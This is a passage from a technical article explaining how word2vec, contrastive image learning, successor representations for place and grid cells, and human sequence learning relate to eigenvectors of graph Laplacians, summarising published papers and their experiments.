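where 𝓛 is the symmetric normalized Laplacian and vvᵀ removes its eigenvector with λ = 0. When R is close to 1, M* is approximately R − 1. If n words are equally frequent, M* therefore has approximately the Laplacian's eigenvectors, with the filter n(1 − λ), and word2vec learns the slowest-varying ones first. Unequal frequencies and strong associations both disturb this match, for the same reasons that unequal degrees and the logarithm disturb it in DeepWalk.

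A ring again avoids the problem, because M* is circulant. For the ring of ten with a window of 5, the first harmonic has an eigenvalue of 6.28 in M*, and all the other eigenvalues are negative. A model with a single vector per node cannot represent negative eigenvalues, so it would learn only a perfect circle, however many dimensions it had. Real vocabularies are less extreme. In the Wikipedia data, 4,795 of the 10,000 eigenvalues were non-negative, far more than 200 dimensions can represent. Karkada and colleagues built on this solution in 2026 to explain the shapes of months and years in word embeddings.

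## Contrastive learning and the graph of augmented examples

Word2vec learns by distinguishing true pairs of words from random ones. Contrastive learning trains image networks in a similar way but makes its own pairs. The training program alters an unlabelled photograph twice at random, for example by cropping, blurring or recolouring it, and the two altered copies (augmentations) form a positive pair. Copies of two independently chosen photographs form a negative pair. Training moves the network's vectors for a positive pair together and those for a negative pair apart. Researchers then usually freeze the network and test it with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on its vectors.

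### The augmentation graph

The pairs implicitly define a graph. *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) calls it the augmentation graph. Its nodes are all the altered copies that the procedure could produce. The edge weight w(x,x′) is the probability that a random photograph yields x as its first altered copy and x′ as its second. The degree w(x) is then the probability that a random altered copy is x.

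Suppose seven objects stand around a table, and each of seven photographs shows a different pair of neighbouring objects. An augmentation crops a photograph to one of its two objects at random, so the graph has seven nodes, one per object. Two crops of the same photograph show the same object half the time and neighbouring objects otherwise. The random-walk matrix P therefore has ½ on its diagonal and ¼ for each neighbour. The graph is a ring, even though no photograph shows the whole table, and it has the same eigenvectors as the graph of the days of the week. The eigenvalues of P are 1, which occurs once, and 0.81, 0.39 and 0.05, which each occur twice.

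An augmentation graph has no negative eigenvalues. For any vector v, vᵀAv is obtained by averaging v over the augmentations of one photograph, squaring that average, and taking the expectation over photographs, so it cannot be negative. The fast-alternating eigenvectors that complicated random-walk embeddings are therefore not a problem here.

In real data, images of two very different French bulldogs may share no augmentation but still be connected through a sequence of images of intermediate dogs. Most of those images will not be in the training set. HaoChen and colleagues therefore define the graph over every image that could occur, and point out that a graph of the training images alone would have almost no edges. Their theory relies on the network to generalize from the training images to the full graph.

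### From the loss to the eigenvectors

HaoChen and colleagues propose the spectral contrastive loss

L(f) = −2E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x′))²]

where f(x) is the network's k-dimensional output for x. The first average is over positive pairs and the second is over independently drawn augmentations. The loss is low when positive pairs have large dot products and unrelated images have dot products near zero.

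To see which features minimize it, start with the normalized adjacency matrix D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), whose entries are w(x,x′)/√(w(x)w(x′)). Suppose we approximate each entry by a dot product u(x)·u(x′) and minimize the total squared error. If we write u(x) = √w(x) f(x), the squared error for one entry expands to

w(x,x′)²/(w(x)w(x′)) − 2w(x,x′) f(x)·f(x′) + w(x)w(x′)(f(x)·f(x′))²

Summed over all x and x′, the first term is a constant because it does not depend on f. In the second term, w(x,x′) is the probability of drawing x and x′ as a positive pair, so the sum is −2E[f(x)·f(x⁺)]. In the third, w(x)w(x′) is the probability of drawing them independently, so the sum is E[(f(x)·f(x′))²]. The factorization error is therefore L(f) plus a constant.

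By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best k-dimensional factorization is, up to a rotation, the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues μ, each multiplied by √μ. These are the slowest-varying eigenvectors of the normalized Laplacian, since λ = 1 − μ. They become eigenvectors of P when their entries are divided by √w(x) to recover f. The spectral filter is 1 − λ for the first k eigenvectors and zero for the rest.

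The constant eigenvector takes up one of the k dimensions. In the table example, a network with three outputs would learn the constant and a perfect circle. With seven outputs, the circle would account for 65% of the variance after centring, and the first seven-pointed star for 31%.

HaoChen and colleagues also prove that a linear probe makes the same predictions if we multiply each point's vector by a positive number or apply an invertible matrix Q to all the vectors. The positive number scales all the class scores for a point equally, and the classifier can compensate for Q by applying Q's inverse. Probes are therefore a poor test of geometry, since stretching a circle into a long ellipse leaves the best probe's accuracy unchanged.

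### When a linear probe succeeds

A linear probe works well if the labels vary slowly over the graph. Suppose there are two classes and N equally likely augmentations, and let g be the vector of each augmentation's most likely label, 0 or 1. Let α be the error rate of the best classifier that predicts the class from a single augmentation. If α is small, two augmentations of the same photograph rarely have different most likely labels. HaoChen and colleagues show that the energy of g under the normalized Laplacian is at most Nα.

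We can split g into a combination of the first k eigenvectors, which a linear probe can reproduce exactly, and a remainder. The remainder's energy is at least λₖ₊₁ times its squared length, so its squared length is at most Nα/λₖ₊₁. The probe's mean squared error is therefore at most α/λₖ₊₁.

HaoChen and colleagues restate this bound in terms of cuts. For any group of nodes, the conductance is the fraction of its edge weight that leads out of the group. Let ρᵢ be the smallest value c for which we can divide the graph into i groups that all have conductance at most c. If k is at least twice the number of classes, the probe's error is at most of order

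α/ρ²

where ρ is taken at i = k/2, rounded down, and logarithmic factors are ignored. If the graph has m well-connected clusters, ρᵢ is small up to i = m and then jumps, so the guarantee is useful when k is greater than 2m. A class may contain several clusters, such as breeds of dog.

They compared networks trained with their loss against two established methods, SimCLR and SimSiam. The table gives linear-probe accuracy after 800 passes through the data.

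| Data set | Spectral loss | SimCLR | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.07% | 90.60% | 91.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.18% | 63.88% | 65.87% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.86% | 48.12% | 46.76% |

On the larger ImageNet, the spectral loss reached 66.97% after 100 passes, between SimCLR's 66.5% and SimSiam's 68.1%. The spectral results in the table are the best of three settings for the length of the output vectors, and the worst setting scored only 40.82% on Tiny-ImageNet. The loss is clearly practical, but these experiments do not show that the networks learned the predicted eigenvectors, because the probes are insensitive to the filter and used an earlier layer than the output f that the theorem describes.

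### Other losses on the same graph

*Contrastive Learning Can Find An Optimal Basis For Approximately View-Invariant Functions* (Johnson, El Hanchi and Maddison, 2022) connects the spectral loss to the losses in common use. With the spectral loss, the dot product f(x)·f(x′) approximates the ratio w(x,x′)/(w(x)w(x′)), whose logarithm is the PMI of the two augmentations. With InfoNCE, the loss used in SimCLR, exp(f(x)·f(x′)/τ) approximates the same ratio for a constant τ, up to a factor that is the same throughout each connected part of the graph.

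SimCLR's dot products therefore approximate a logarithm, which can change the eigenvectors, as it does in DeepWalk. Johnson and colleagues undo the logarithm by applying PCA to the exponentials of the dot products, which is a form of kernel PCA. They prove that with the exact ratio, the coordinates are the eigenvectors of P, each multiplied by √μ.

They also prove that these eigenvectors are the best features when all we know about a target function is that its average squared difference across positive pairs is at most ε. If cᵢ is the target's coefficient on eigenvector i, this average equals the sum of 2(1 − μᵢ)cᵢ², so omitting eigenvector i adds a squared error of at most ε/(2(1 − μᵢ)). This bound is largest for slow eigenvectors, so keeping the d slowest ones gives the smallest worst-case error of any d features. For the objects around the table, the constant and the circle leave an error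 of at most 0.82ε, whereas replacing the circle with the first star raises the bound to 2.66ε.

Their experiments check the eigenvectors directly, which linear probes do not. They used two small tasks for which they could calculate the exact ratio. One used points on a grid, paired if they fell in the same rectangle, and the other used handwritten digits reduced to a few random pixels. With enough tuning, networks trained with different losses learned good approximations of the same eigenvectors. The approximations got worse when the researchers fixed the length of the output vectors, reduced their dimension, or used augmentations that kept more of each digit. Keeping more of each digit made more of the eigenvalues close to 1, so they were harder to separate.

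Balestriero and LeCun (2022), in *Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Recover Global and Local Spectral Embedding Methods*, match three training methods to older spectral ones:

| Training method | Corresponding spectral method | Dimensions used |
|---|---|---|
| VICReg | Laplacian eigenmaps | Can use all available dimensions |
| SimCLR | ISOMAP, a form of multidimensional scaling | At most the rank of the similarity matrix |
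| Barlow Twins | Kernel canonical correlation analysis, which finds features that agree across two views | At most the rank of the similarity matrix |

The match is clearest for VICReg, which has no negative pairs. One term of its loss is the Dirichlet energy of the vectors on the graph of positive pairs. The other two keep each output's variance from shrinking and discourage correlations between outputs. If we require these two terms to be zero, the problem becomes Laplacian eigenmaps. If we instead penalize a slightly simplified form of them, the filter is 1 − rλ while that is positive, where r is the relative weight of the energy term. Balestriero and LeCun recommend a small r when the positive pairs are a poor guide to the eventual task. Their exact solution for SimCLR replaces InfoNCE with a squared error, but *Contrastive Learning Is Spectral Clustering On Similarity Graph* (2023) proves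 an equivalence with spectral clustering for InfoNCE itself.

*Contextures* (2025) extends the idea beyond contrastive learning to supervised learning and manifold learning, using a single operator that relates inputs to their contexts. *Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization* (2026) says the "now-standard" view is that the differences between self-supervised losses are "largely cosmetic". This is reasonable if we care only about which eigenvectors a probe can use, but the differences do affect the shape in a PCA plot, because eigenmaps give all the retained eigenvectors equal size, the spectral loss gives slow ones more weight, and InfoNCE adds a logarithm.

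### Captions and next words

The two items in a positive pair can be of different kinds. CLIP trains an image network and a text network together, using photographs and their captions as positive pairs. The graph is then bipartite, meaning that every edge joins an image to a text. Two images are related if they share a caption or have captions in common with other images. *Contrastive Learning Is Spectral Clustering On Similarity Graph* proves that CLIP performs spectral clustering on this graph.

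*Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026) studies how a hierarchy of concepts passes from images to text. For a simplified linear loss, the best text vector for a concept points in the direction of the average of its image vectors minus a multiple of the average for the root of the hierarchy. The text vectors therefore reproduce the hierarchy with some distortion. More data reduces the distortion from sampling, but not the distortion from subtracting the root average.

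Next-token prediction, the usual training task for language models, also pairs two kinds of item, a context and the word that follows it. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyses a matrix of words against contexts, similar to a table of co-occurrence counts. The matrix's singular vectors act as concepts, and words that align more strongly with a concept have embeddings closer to it. This resembles the result for word2vec, but with whole contexts in place of single neighbouring words. According to *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026), it is still not fully understood why token prediction gives such broadly useful representations.

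### What if different images share no augmentations?

All these guarantees depend on how well the graph connects related images. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) finds that better connectivity narrows the gap between pretraining performance and performance on later tasks. If each photograph of the table showed only one object, the graph would have no links between objects. Every eigenvalue of P would then be 1, and a network could place the objects around a circle in any order without raising the loss.

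Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, argue that real image data may be close to this case. They prove that if different images share no augmentations, and the network has few outputs compared with the number of images, then for any representation there is another with an equal or lower loss whose probe accuracy is near chance. They prove this by shuffling the vectors among the images, which preserves the structure of the pairs but scrambles the classes. Under these conditions, a guarantee based only on the graph and the loss value cannot be useful.

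They illustrate this with inputs whose coordinates are all 1 or −1. The label depends on the first few coordinates, and augmentation shrinks the others by a random factor. Since shrinking preserves the signs, the original can be recovered from any of its augmentations.

| Representation | Contrastive loss | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed to be good | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed to be bad | 4.939 | 50% |
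| Trained two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| The same, trained with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Trained linear map | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear map has the highest loss but nearly perfect accuracy, because it cannot represent the bad solutions that a more flexible network can.

To test whether real augmentations overlap, Saunshi and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images from the same class an augmentation came from. It was right more than 99.5% of the time. By their bound, an error rate of 0.5% means λₖ₊₁ is at most about 0.01 when k is small compared with the number of images, which makes the guarantee very weak. But the classifier only had to distinguish 5,000 images, while the theory concerns all possible images. HaoChen and colleagues had already expected the graph of a training set to have almost no edges.

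A second experiment avoids this problem. Saunshi and colleagues added a few pseudorandom pixels to each image so that different images could never share an augmentation. Two architectures, a vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, reached a much lower contrastive loss than a ResNet (a type of convolutional network), but their accuracy was close to chance. The ResNet ignored the extra pixels and still classified the images well. But all three architectures behaved similarly with SimCLR's usual augmentations, so the experiment is better evidence that this failure can happen than that it usually does.

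### Eigenvectors that the network can compute

In *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, HaoChen and Ma (2022) accept the objection and add the network's architecture to the theory. They consider only the slow eigenvectors of the graph that the network can compute.

One of their examples has four unconnected clusters at the corners of a square. The Laplacian has the eigenvalue 0 four times, so the graph alone does not favour any arrangement of the clusters. But a linear network can represent only the eigenvectors that separate left from right and top from bottom, or mixtures of the two, so with two outputs it must reproduce the square. The shape comes from the clusters' positions in the input and the linearity of the network.

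The difference in dimension can be very large for inputs like those of Saunshi and colleagues. Suppose there are 20 coordinates, augmentation leaves three unchanged, and the label is one of these three. HaoChen and Ma prove that a linear network with three outputs always allows a perfect probe. An unrestricted network with as many as 2¹⁹ (524,288) outputs could minimize the loss and still not allow one.

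They also tested four architectures on CIFAR-10 by estimating how well each could divide the images into m groups without separating positive pairs. A perfect division would score zero. For a ResNet-101, the score rose from 0.053 with 10 groups to 0.163 with 100 and 0.459 with 300. HaoChen and Ma take this rise as support for their assumption that networks can represent only a few well-separated clusters. However, the score would rise somewhat in any case, because it is an average over the m slowest functions and each additional function varies faster than the last. The differences between architectures on the same graph are more informative. With 10 groups, a ResNet-18 scored 0.131 and a vision transformer 0.072.

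The theory requires the number of outputs to equal the number of slow eigenvectors that the network can compute. With more outputs, the network may learn the wrong features and omit useful ones. HaoChen and Ma also leave open the effects of InfoNCE and of the training algorithm. These can be as large as the effect of weight decay in the experiment of Saunshi and colleagues. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that when the training pairs are not diverse enough, the contrastive loss cannot recover the underlying geometry without suitable constraints on the network, however much data is used.

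## Predictive maps: place cells and grid cells

As an animal explores a room, each position forms a positive pair with the next. If we divide the floor into small patches and link each patch to those within one step, the room becomes a graph. A theory from reinforcement learning uses the random-walk matrix P of this graph to explain place cells and grid cells, two kinds of neuron in the mammalian brain.

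A place cell, in the hippocampus, typically fires when the animal is in one part of the room, called the cell's place field. A grid cell, in the nearby entorhinal cortex, fires at many places that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, list further facts that a theory of grid cells has to explain. Grid cells come in a handful of modules. Within a module, the cells' lattices have the same spacing and orientation, but each is shifted by a different amount. The lattice differs from module to module.

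### The successor representation

In 1993 Dayan proposed representing each state by the states that are likely to follow it. The successor representation is the matrix

M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Entry (i,j) is the expected number of visits to j by an animal that starts at i, with a visit t steps ahead counting as γᵗ. If γ = 0.95, a visit 14 steps ahead counts about half. The second form follows because multiplying the sum by I − γP cancels every term except I.

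Multiplying M by the list of rewards at each state gives each state's value, which is the discounted reward the animal can expect from there. If the food moves, only the list of rewards changes, and the animal can compute new values without relearning the room.

The animal can learn M without knowing P. Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017), in *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, use temporal-difference learning, which updates row i after every move from i to k:

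M(i,j) ← M(i,j) + η[δᵢⱼ + γM(k,j) − M(i,j)]

Here η is the learning rate, and δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The bracket is the difference between a new prediction and the old one, where the new prediction adds the current visit to the discounted predictions from the next state. Suppose M starts as the identity matrix and η = 0.1. A first move from A to B raises M(A,B) from 0 to 0.095. If the animal later moves from C to A, M(C,B) rises to 0.009, even though it has never gone directly from C to B. The average update is zero when M = I + γPM, so M = (I − γP)⁻¹.

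### The filter and proto-value functions

If Pv = μv, then Mv = (1 + γμ + γ²μ² + …)v. The series sums to the spectral filter 1/(1 − γμ).

| Eigenvalue μ of P | Filter with γ = 0.95 | Filter with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.9 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

The filter is positive and falls steadily over the whole spectrum, so the fast-alternating eigenvectors don't complicate the analysis as they do for DeepWalk. With μ = 1 − λ, the filter is proportional to 1/(λ + (1 − γ)/γ), which has the same form as the covariance filter for features that vary smoothly over a graph, with (1 − γ)/γ in place of 1/σ².

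As Stachenfeld and colleagues point out, γ changes the weights of the eigenvectors but not the eigenvectors. If P is symmetric, the variance along each axis in a PCA plot of the rows of M is proportional to the square of the filter. For a random walk round the seven days of the week, the two axes that show the days as a circle account for 86% of the variance with γ = 0.95 and 62% with γ = 0.5.

Reinforcement learning researchers used these eigenvectors before anyone connected them with grid cells. In *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features*, Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz (2026) credit this use to Mahadevan (2005) and Mahadevan and Maggioni (2007). Mahadevan called the slow Laplacian eigenvectors proto-value functions because an agent can approximate the values of states by combining a few of them.

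Côté-Gauthier and colleagues use the filter to avoid learning M. Their agent fits the rewards with a weighted sum of eigenvectors, then multiplies each weight by 1/(1 − γμ) to get the values. They tested it in an 84-cell grid where the goal switched between two places every 250,000 steps. The agent's return stayed near the maximum through every switch, while two neural-network agents lost most of theirs. However, the network agents had to learn from images, whereas the spectral agent knew which cell it was in. Each node of its graph was a cell paired with an action, because eigenvectors of the graph of cells alone cannot in general represent the value of each action in a room with walls. The experiment shows that the eigenvectors are useful for planning but does not test whether brains use them.

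### Place fields as columns of M

Stachenfeld and colleagues propose that each place cell represents one state j and fires in proportion to M(i,j) when the animal is at i. The activity of all the cells at one position is a row of M, and one cell's firing across the room is a column. For a random walk in an open room, each column is a round bump that fades with distance. A traditional model, in which firing depends on the straight-line distance from the centre of the field, predicts nearly the same bump, so telling the two models apart requires less ordinary conditions.

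Walls are one such condition, because patches on opposite sides of a wall are many steps apart, so the predicted field stops at the wall. Several experiments have found distorted place fields around barriers. Alvernhe and colleagues blocked a path in a maze and found that fields near the barrier changed much more than distant ones, as they do in the simulation. But a model that measures distance along walkable paths also predicts that fields stop at walls.

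The direction of travel is a better test. If an animal always runs to the right along a track, M(i,j) is γ^(j−i) for positions i up to j and zero beyond j. With γ = 0.95, the cell for position j fires at 60% of its peak rate ten steps before j and does not fire after it. Mehta and colleagues recorded place fields that were symmetric at first and stretched backwards along the track as rats ran it repeatedly in one direction. Stachenfeld and colleagues reproduced this asymmetry with a simulated animal that moved right 90% of the time. Neither distance model can produce it, because distance is the same in both directions.

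The evidence on rewards only partly supports the model. Hollup and colleagues had rats swim round a ring-shaped pool to a hidden platform. The segment with the platform contained the most place fields, and the segment before it had the second most. In the model, this asymmetry arises because the animal lingers at the platform and approaches it from one side. The model also predicts larger fields near the platform, but the measured fields were about the same size everywhere. Stachenfeld and colleagues accept that their account of rewards is incomplete.

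Later models replace the patches of floor with signals that the brain is known to have. De Cothi and Barry (2020), in *Neurobiological successor features for spatial navigation*, start from boundary vector cells, which respond to walls at particular distances and directions. They report a good match between their model and recordings from stretched rooms and rooms with added barriers. *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* applies temporal-difference learning to the recorded paths of rodents. The animals tend to run along walls and stay near corners, so the learned fields extend along the walls and into the corners, much like those of neurons in the subiculum, a neighbouring region.

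### Grid fields as eigenvectors

Stachenfeld and colleagues propose that each grid cell's firing map is an eigenvector of M with its negative values set to zero. They calculated these maps for a random walk and compared them with recordings by Krupic and colleagues (the first three rows of the table), Derdikman and colleagues (the hairpin maze) and Carpenter and colleagues (the two compartments).

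| Enclosure | Recorded grid cells | Eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|
| Square | Consistent orientation relative to the walls | Almost always line up with a wall |
| Circle | More variable orientation | Highly variable orientation |
| Trapezoid | Left and right halves less alike than in a square | Also less alike |
| Hairpin maze | Pattern breaks up and often repeats in alternate arms | Also often repeats in alternate arms |
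| Two connected compartments | Same pattern in each at first, then one pattern across both after several days | Same change, if the simulation starts with separate eigenvectors for each compartment |

These are good qualitative matches for how the grid pattern responds to walls, and they make it hard to treat the grid as a fixed measure of distance unaffected by the room. But the theory fits the hexagonal lattice itself much less well.

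A square room is an open grid, so its eigenvectors are products of two cosines, cos(πja)cos(πkb), where a and b are the distances along the two sides as fractions of their length, and j and k are whole numbers. The peaks of each product form a rectangular lattice. Stachenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that in rectangular rooms their patterns can have different spacings in the two directions, whereas real grid cells have roughly the same spacing in all directions.

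A hexagonal pattern is the sum of three plane waves (sets of parallel stripes) with the same wavelength and directions 60° apart. We can describe each wave by an arrow (j,k) that gives its number of half-waves along each side of the room. To make a perfect hexagonal pattern from eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue, three of these arrows must have equal length and add up to zero. Placed end to end, they would form an equilateral triangle whose corners all have whole-number coordinates, which is impossible.

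Some combinations of eigenvectors come close to a hexagonal grid. For example, cos(8πa) + 2cos(4πa)cos(7πb) is a sum of three waves whose directions are within one degree of the ideal 60-degree spacing. On a finely divided floor, its two eigenvectors have eigenvalues in the ratio 64 to 65, so a small disturbance could mix them. But nothing in the successor representation favours this mixture over others, and the filter gives more weight to the more than fifty eigenvectors that vary more slowly than these two.

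Dorrell and Whittington conclude that the eigenvectors are poor models of grid cells. Many look like bands or shapeless blobs, especially in rooms that are not square. The predicted modules also contain only two cells each, whereas real modules contain many shifted copies of the same pattern. In a square room, swapping the two axes turns one eigenvector into another with the same eigenvalue, but shifting the pattern sideways does not, because every cosine must have a peak or a trough at the wall.

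### From squares to hexagons

The missing constraint may be that firing rates and excitatory connections cannot be negative. In *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs*, Dordek, Soudry and colleagues (2016) simulated 625 place cells that all send signals to one output neuron. A Hebbian learning rule strengthened the connections from place cells that were active at the same time as the output neuron. This rule is known to find the first principal component of its input.

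They ran about 1,500 simulations, with and without a constraint that kept the connections non-negative. The gridness score in the table is high when a map looks the same after a 60° rotation but not after a 30° rotation.

| Method | Gridness, unconstrained | Gridness, non-negative |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian network | 0.30 | 1.07 |
| Direct PCA | 0.27 | 1.13 |

Requiring the solutions to be non-negative changed their patterns from square to hexagonal. This constraint is plausible because most connections from the hippocampus to the entorhinal cortex are excitatory.

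Requiring patterns to be non-negative favours hexagons. To make a pattern of waves non-negative, we have to add a constant at least as large as the depth of its lowest trough. The sum of three equal waves at 60° ranges from 3 down to −1.5, because their peaks coincide but their troughs do not. Relative to each pattern's standard deviation, the constant must be at least 1.22 for this hexagonal pattern, 1.41 for a single wave and 2 for two perpendicular waves. The constant uses up part of the fixed total connection strength but captures none of the input's variance, so the pattern that needs the smallest constant captures the most variance. Adding finer waves can make the troughs of all three patterns shallower, which narrows the gap. For a very large room, Dordek and colleagues found a hexagonal solution that scored 0.2558 on their objective, and proved that no square or striped pattern can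 exceed 0.25.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, extended this result to recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves. They trained the networks on path integration, which means keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements. The networks had to report their position as a pattern of place-cell activity. The results depended on the place cells and the constraint:

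| Place cells | Constraint | Patterns learned |
|---|---|---|
| Broad bumps | None | Square grids |
| Bumps surrounded by inhibition | None | Irregular patterns |
| Bumps surrounded by inhibition | Non-negative | Hexagonal grids |

The surrounding inhibition changes the spectral filter. The principal components are approximately plane waves, and with plain Gaussian bumps the longest waves have the most variance. A bump surrounded by inhibition is a difference of two Gaussians, whose filter is zero for the constant component, peaks at an intermediate wavelength and falls at shorter ones. The waves with the most variance therefore form a ring, with similar wavelengths but different directions, and the non-negativity constraint selects triplets from this ring. In simulations by Dordek and colleagues, plain Gaussian place cells did not produce hexagonal grids even with this constraint.

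To explain hexagons, these models use the eigenvectors of a smooth similarity matrix without the filter that falls as λ grows, so the slowest eigenvectors no longer dominate. Their grid spacing also depends on the width of a place field, whereas the wavelengths of the room's eigenvectors depend on the length of its sides. In a large room, Dordek and colleagues found a spacing of about 7.5 times the place-field width. Their model produced two modules with a spacing ratio of about 1.4, close to the measured 1.42, but recordings show at least five modules.

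### The dispute over trained networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, challenged the claim that path integration by itself leads to grid cells. They found that trained networks almost always learn to path-integrate but almost never develop grid-like units unless researchers choose and tune the target outputs to produce them, and that even then the units lack key properties of biological grid cells. The McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022) likewise reports that very few networks developed grid-cell-like activity without specific constraints.

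Sorscher and colleagues can answer that their theory predicts these failures. Under the theory, a network without surrounding inhibition and non-negative activity should not form hexagons, and they use this to explain why two earlier groups found square or irregular patterns. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues maintain that the grids come from mechanisms unrelated to path integration.

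The two sides largely agree about which networks form grids but disagree about whether the settings those networks need are evidence about the brain. Dorrell and Whittington don't consider fine-tuning a fatal problem, since the brain could simply have the right settings. They consider the place cells used in these models a more serious problem. Plain Gaussians fit recorded place fields better than differences of Gaussians do, and many realistic choices of place cell produce no grids in the models.

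Dorrell and Whittington also argue that path integration contributes to the shared orientation of grid cells in a real module. Non-negative PCA alone gives hexagonal maps whose orientations fall into two groups 30° apart. When a network also has to path-integrate, the lattices line up. If all the cells are shifted copies of one another, a step north always passes activity from a given cell to the same neighbour, wherever the animal is in the room.

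### The torus

In 2022 Gardner and colleagues reported that the joint activity of the grid cells in a module lies on a torus. They used persistent homology, a method that counts the holes in a cloud of points, to analyse recordings from rats. A torus has one connected piece, two independent loops and one enclosed cavity. Sorscher and colleagues found the same counts in their trained network.

The room's graph, an open grid, predicts a flat sheet, so the torus must come from the repetition of the firing pattern. If the animal moves one spacing along a lattice direction, every cell in the module returns to its earlier firing rate. The module's activity therefore depends only on the animal's position within one repeating tile, a rhombus. Opposite edges of the tile have identical activity, so joining each pair of edges makes a torus.

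An animal crossing the room therefore goes around the torus several times, as Sorscher and colleagues observed in their network. Many separate places in the room correspond to the same point on the torus, so the brain needs several modules with different spacings to tell them apart.

The torus does match a different Laplacian, the one for the tile with its opposite edges joined. The slowest-varying non-constant eigenvectors of this Laplacian are three cosines and three sines, one pair for each direction of the hexagonal lattice. Sorscher and colleagues found their torus in a six-dimensional space, as three rings, one each for movement at 0°, 60° and 120°. In the full space of 4,096 units, the activity returned only approximately to its starting point, because many units had irregular patterns.

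Gardner and colleagues found that the torus persisted across different rooms and during sleep. This fits an older explanation, the continuous attractor network, in which the connections between grid cells keep their activity on a torus whatever room the animal is in. Dorrell and Whittington report recent evidence for this model. Some entorhinal cells respond to both grid position and direction of movement. Connections estimated from spike timing run from these cells to grid cells whose grids are shifted in that direction, as the model requires.

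### Policies and one-way transitions

The matrix P depends on both the room and the animal's policy, its rule for choosing where to go. If an animal always runs the same way round a ring of seven places, P moves every position along by one. Each cosine and sine pair of the ring then combines into complex eigenvectors with eigenvalues μ = cos θ ± i sin θ, where θ is the angle between successive places in that pair's drawing. The filter also becomes complex, and the variance is proportional to its squared magnitude. With γ = 0.95, the circle's share of the variance falls from 86% to 66%.

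An open track is more of a problem for the theory of grid cells. If the animal moves right through four places and stays at the last one, P has only two independent eigenvectors, (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 0), and neither gives the order of the places. M still exists, and its columns have the backward-stretched shape of the place fields that Mehta and colleagues recorded. One-way running therefore gives the best evidence for the theory of place cells but leaves the theory of grid cells without smooth eigenvectors.

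*Prediction and Generalisation over Directed Actions by Grid Cells* (Yu, Behrens and Burgess, 2020) proposes a solution based on plane waves. In a space without walls, a step in any direction shifts every wave without changing its wavelength. All directions of movement therefore share the same eigenvectors and differ only in their complex eigenvalues, so one set of grid cells can predict the result of any movement. Walls break this symmetry. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues note that if a wall blocks one of the routes, moving right and then up can lead to a different place from moving up and then right, so the two actions cannot share a full set of eigenvectors.

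Another solution is to calculate the map for a fixed policy instead of the animal's current one. Piray and Daw proposed this for grid cells in 2021, using a default policy that stays the same when the animal's goals change. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues do the same in their artificial agent. When they estimate the graph from experience, they add the transitions in both directions, which makes the matrix symmetric and its eigenvectors real.

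A fixed policy would help explain why grid cells are so stable. Stachenfeld and colleagues used a random walk for their grid simulations but expected frequently visited areas to take up more of the grid. Dorrell and Whittington see this sensitivity as a weakness of the theory. They argue that its eigenvectors form clean grids only for random, undirected movement, while real grid cells stay hexagonal under a wider range of conditions.

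## How people learn graphs of arbitrary objects

The states in a successor representation need not be places. To study other kinds of state, psychologists assign unrelated pictures to the nodes of a graph and show people a random walk on it, one picture at a time. The participants never see the graph and usually do a distracting task, such as judging whether each picture is mirror-reversed. Because the pictures are assigned to nodes at random, any relation that later appears between two of them should come from the sequence.

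### Communities with hidden borders

*Neural representations of events arise from temporal community structure* (Schapiro, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) used 15 abstract pictures in three communities of five. Within a community, every picture is linked to every other, except that the two border pictures are each linked to a picture in a neighbouring community instead of to each other. Each picture therefore has four links, and each of the four linked pictures follows it with probability ¼. A learner who counted transitions accurately would find a step across a border no more surprising than any other step.

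The participants nevertheless came to perceive these steps as boundaries between events. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through blood oxygen, also showed more similar activity patterns for pictures from the same community. Slow eigenvectors predict this similarity, but so does any theory in which pictures that occur close together in time come to evoke similar activity. The brain evidence is also less consistent than the behavioural evidence. In *Incidental learning of predictive temporal context within cortical representations of visual shape*, activity in 14 regions of the cortex better distinguished pictures from different communities, but activity in 13 others better distinguished pictures from the same community.

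### Memory errors as a spectral filter

Lynn, Kahn and colleagues (2020), in *Abstract representations of events arise from mental errors in learning and memory*, measured the effect of borders on reaction times and proposed a formula for it. They used the same kind of graph, with each node shown as a row of five squares, one or two of them red, and participants pressed the matching keys. People respond faster to what they expect. Over walks of 1,500 steps, they responded 35 milliseconds faster to steps within a community than to steps across a border. They were also 23 milliseconds faster on this graph than on a wrapped 3×5 grid, where every transition also has a probability of ¼. The data came from 286 people.

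A random walk tends to stay within a community, so people might respond faster there only because they have recently seen the same items. Lynn and colleagues corrected for this statistically. They also tested 120 people with walks that visit each node exactly once, and the border effect remained.

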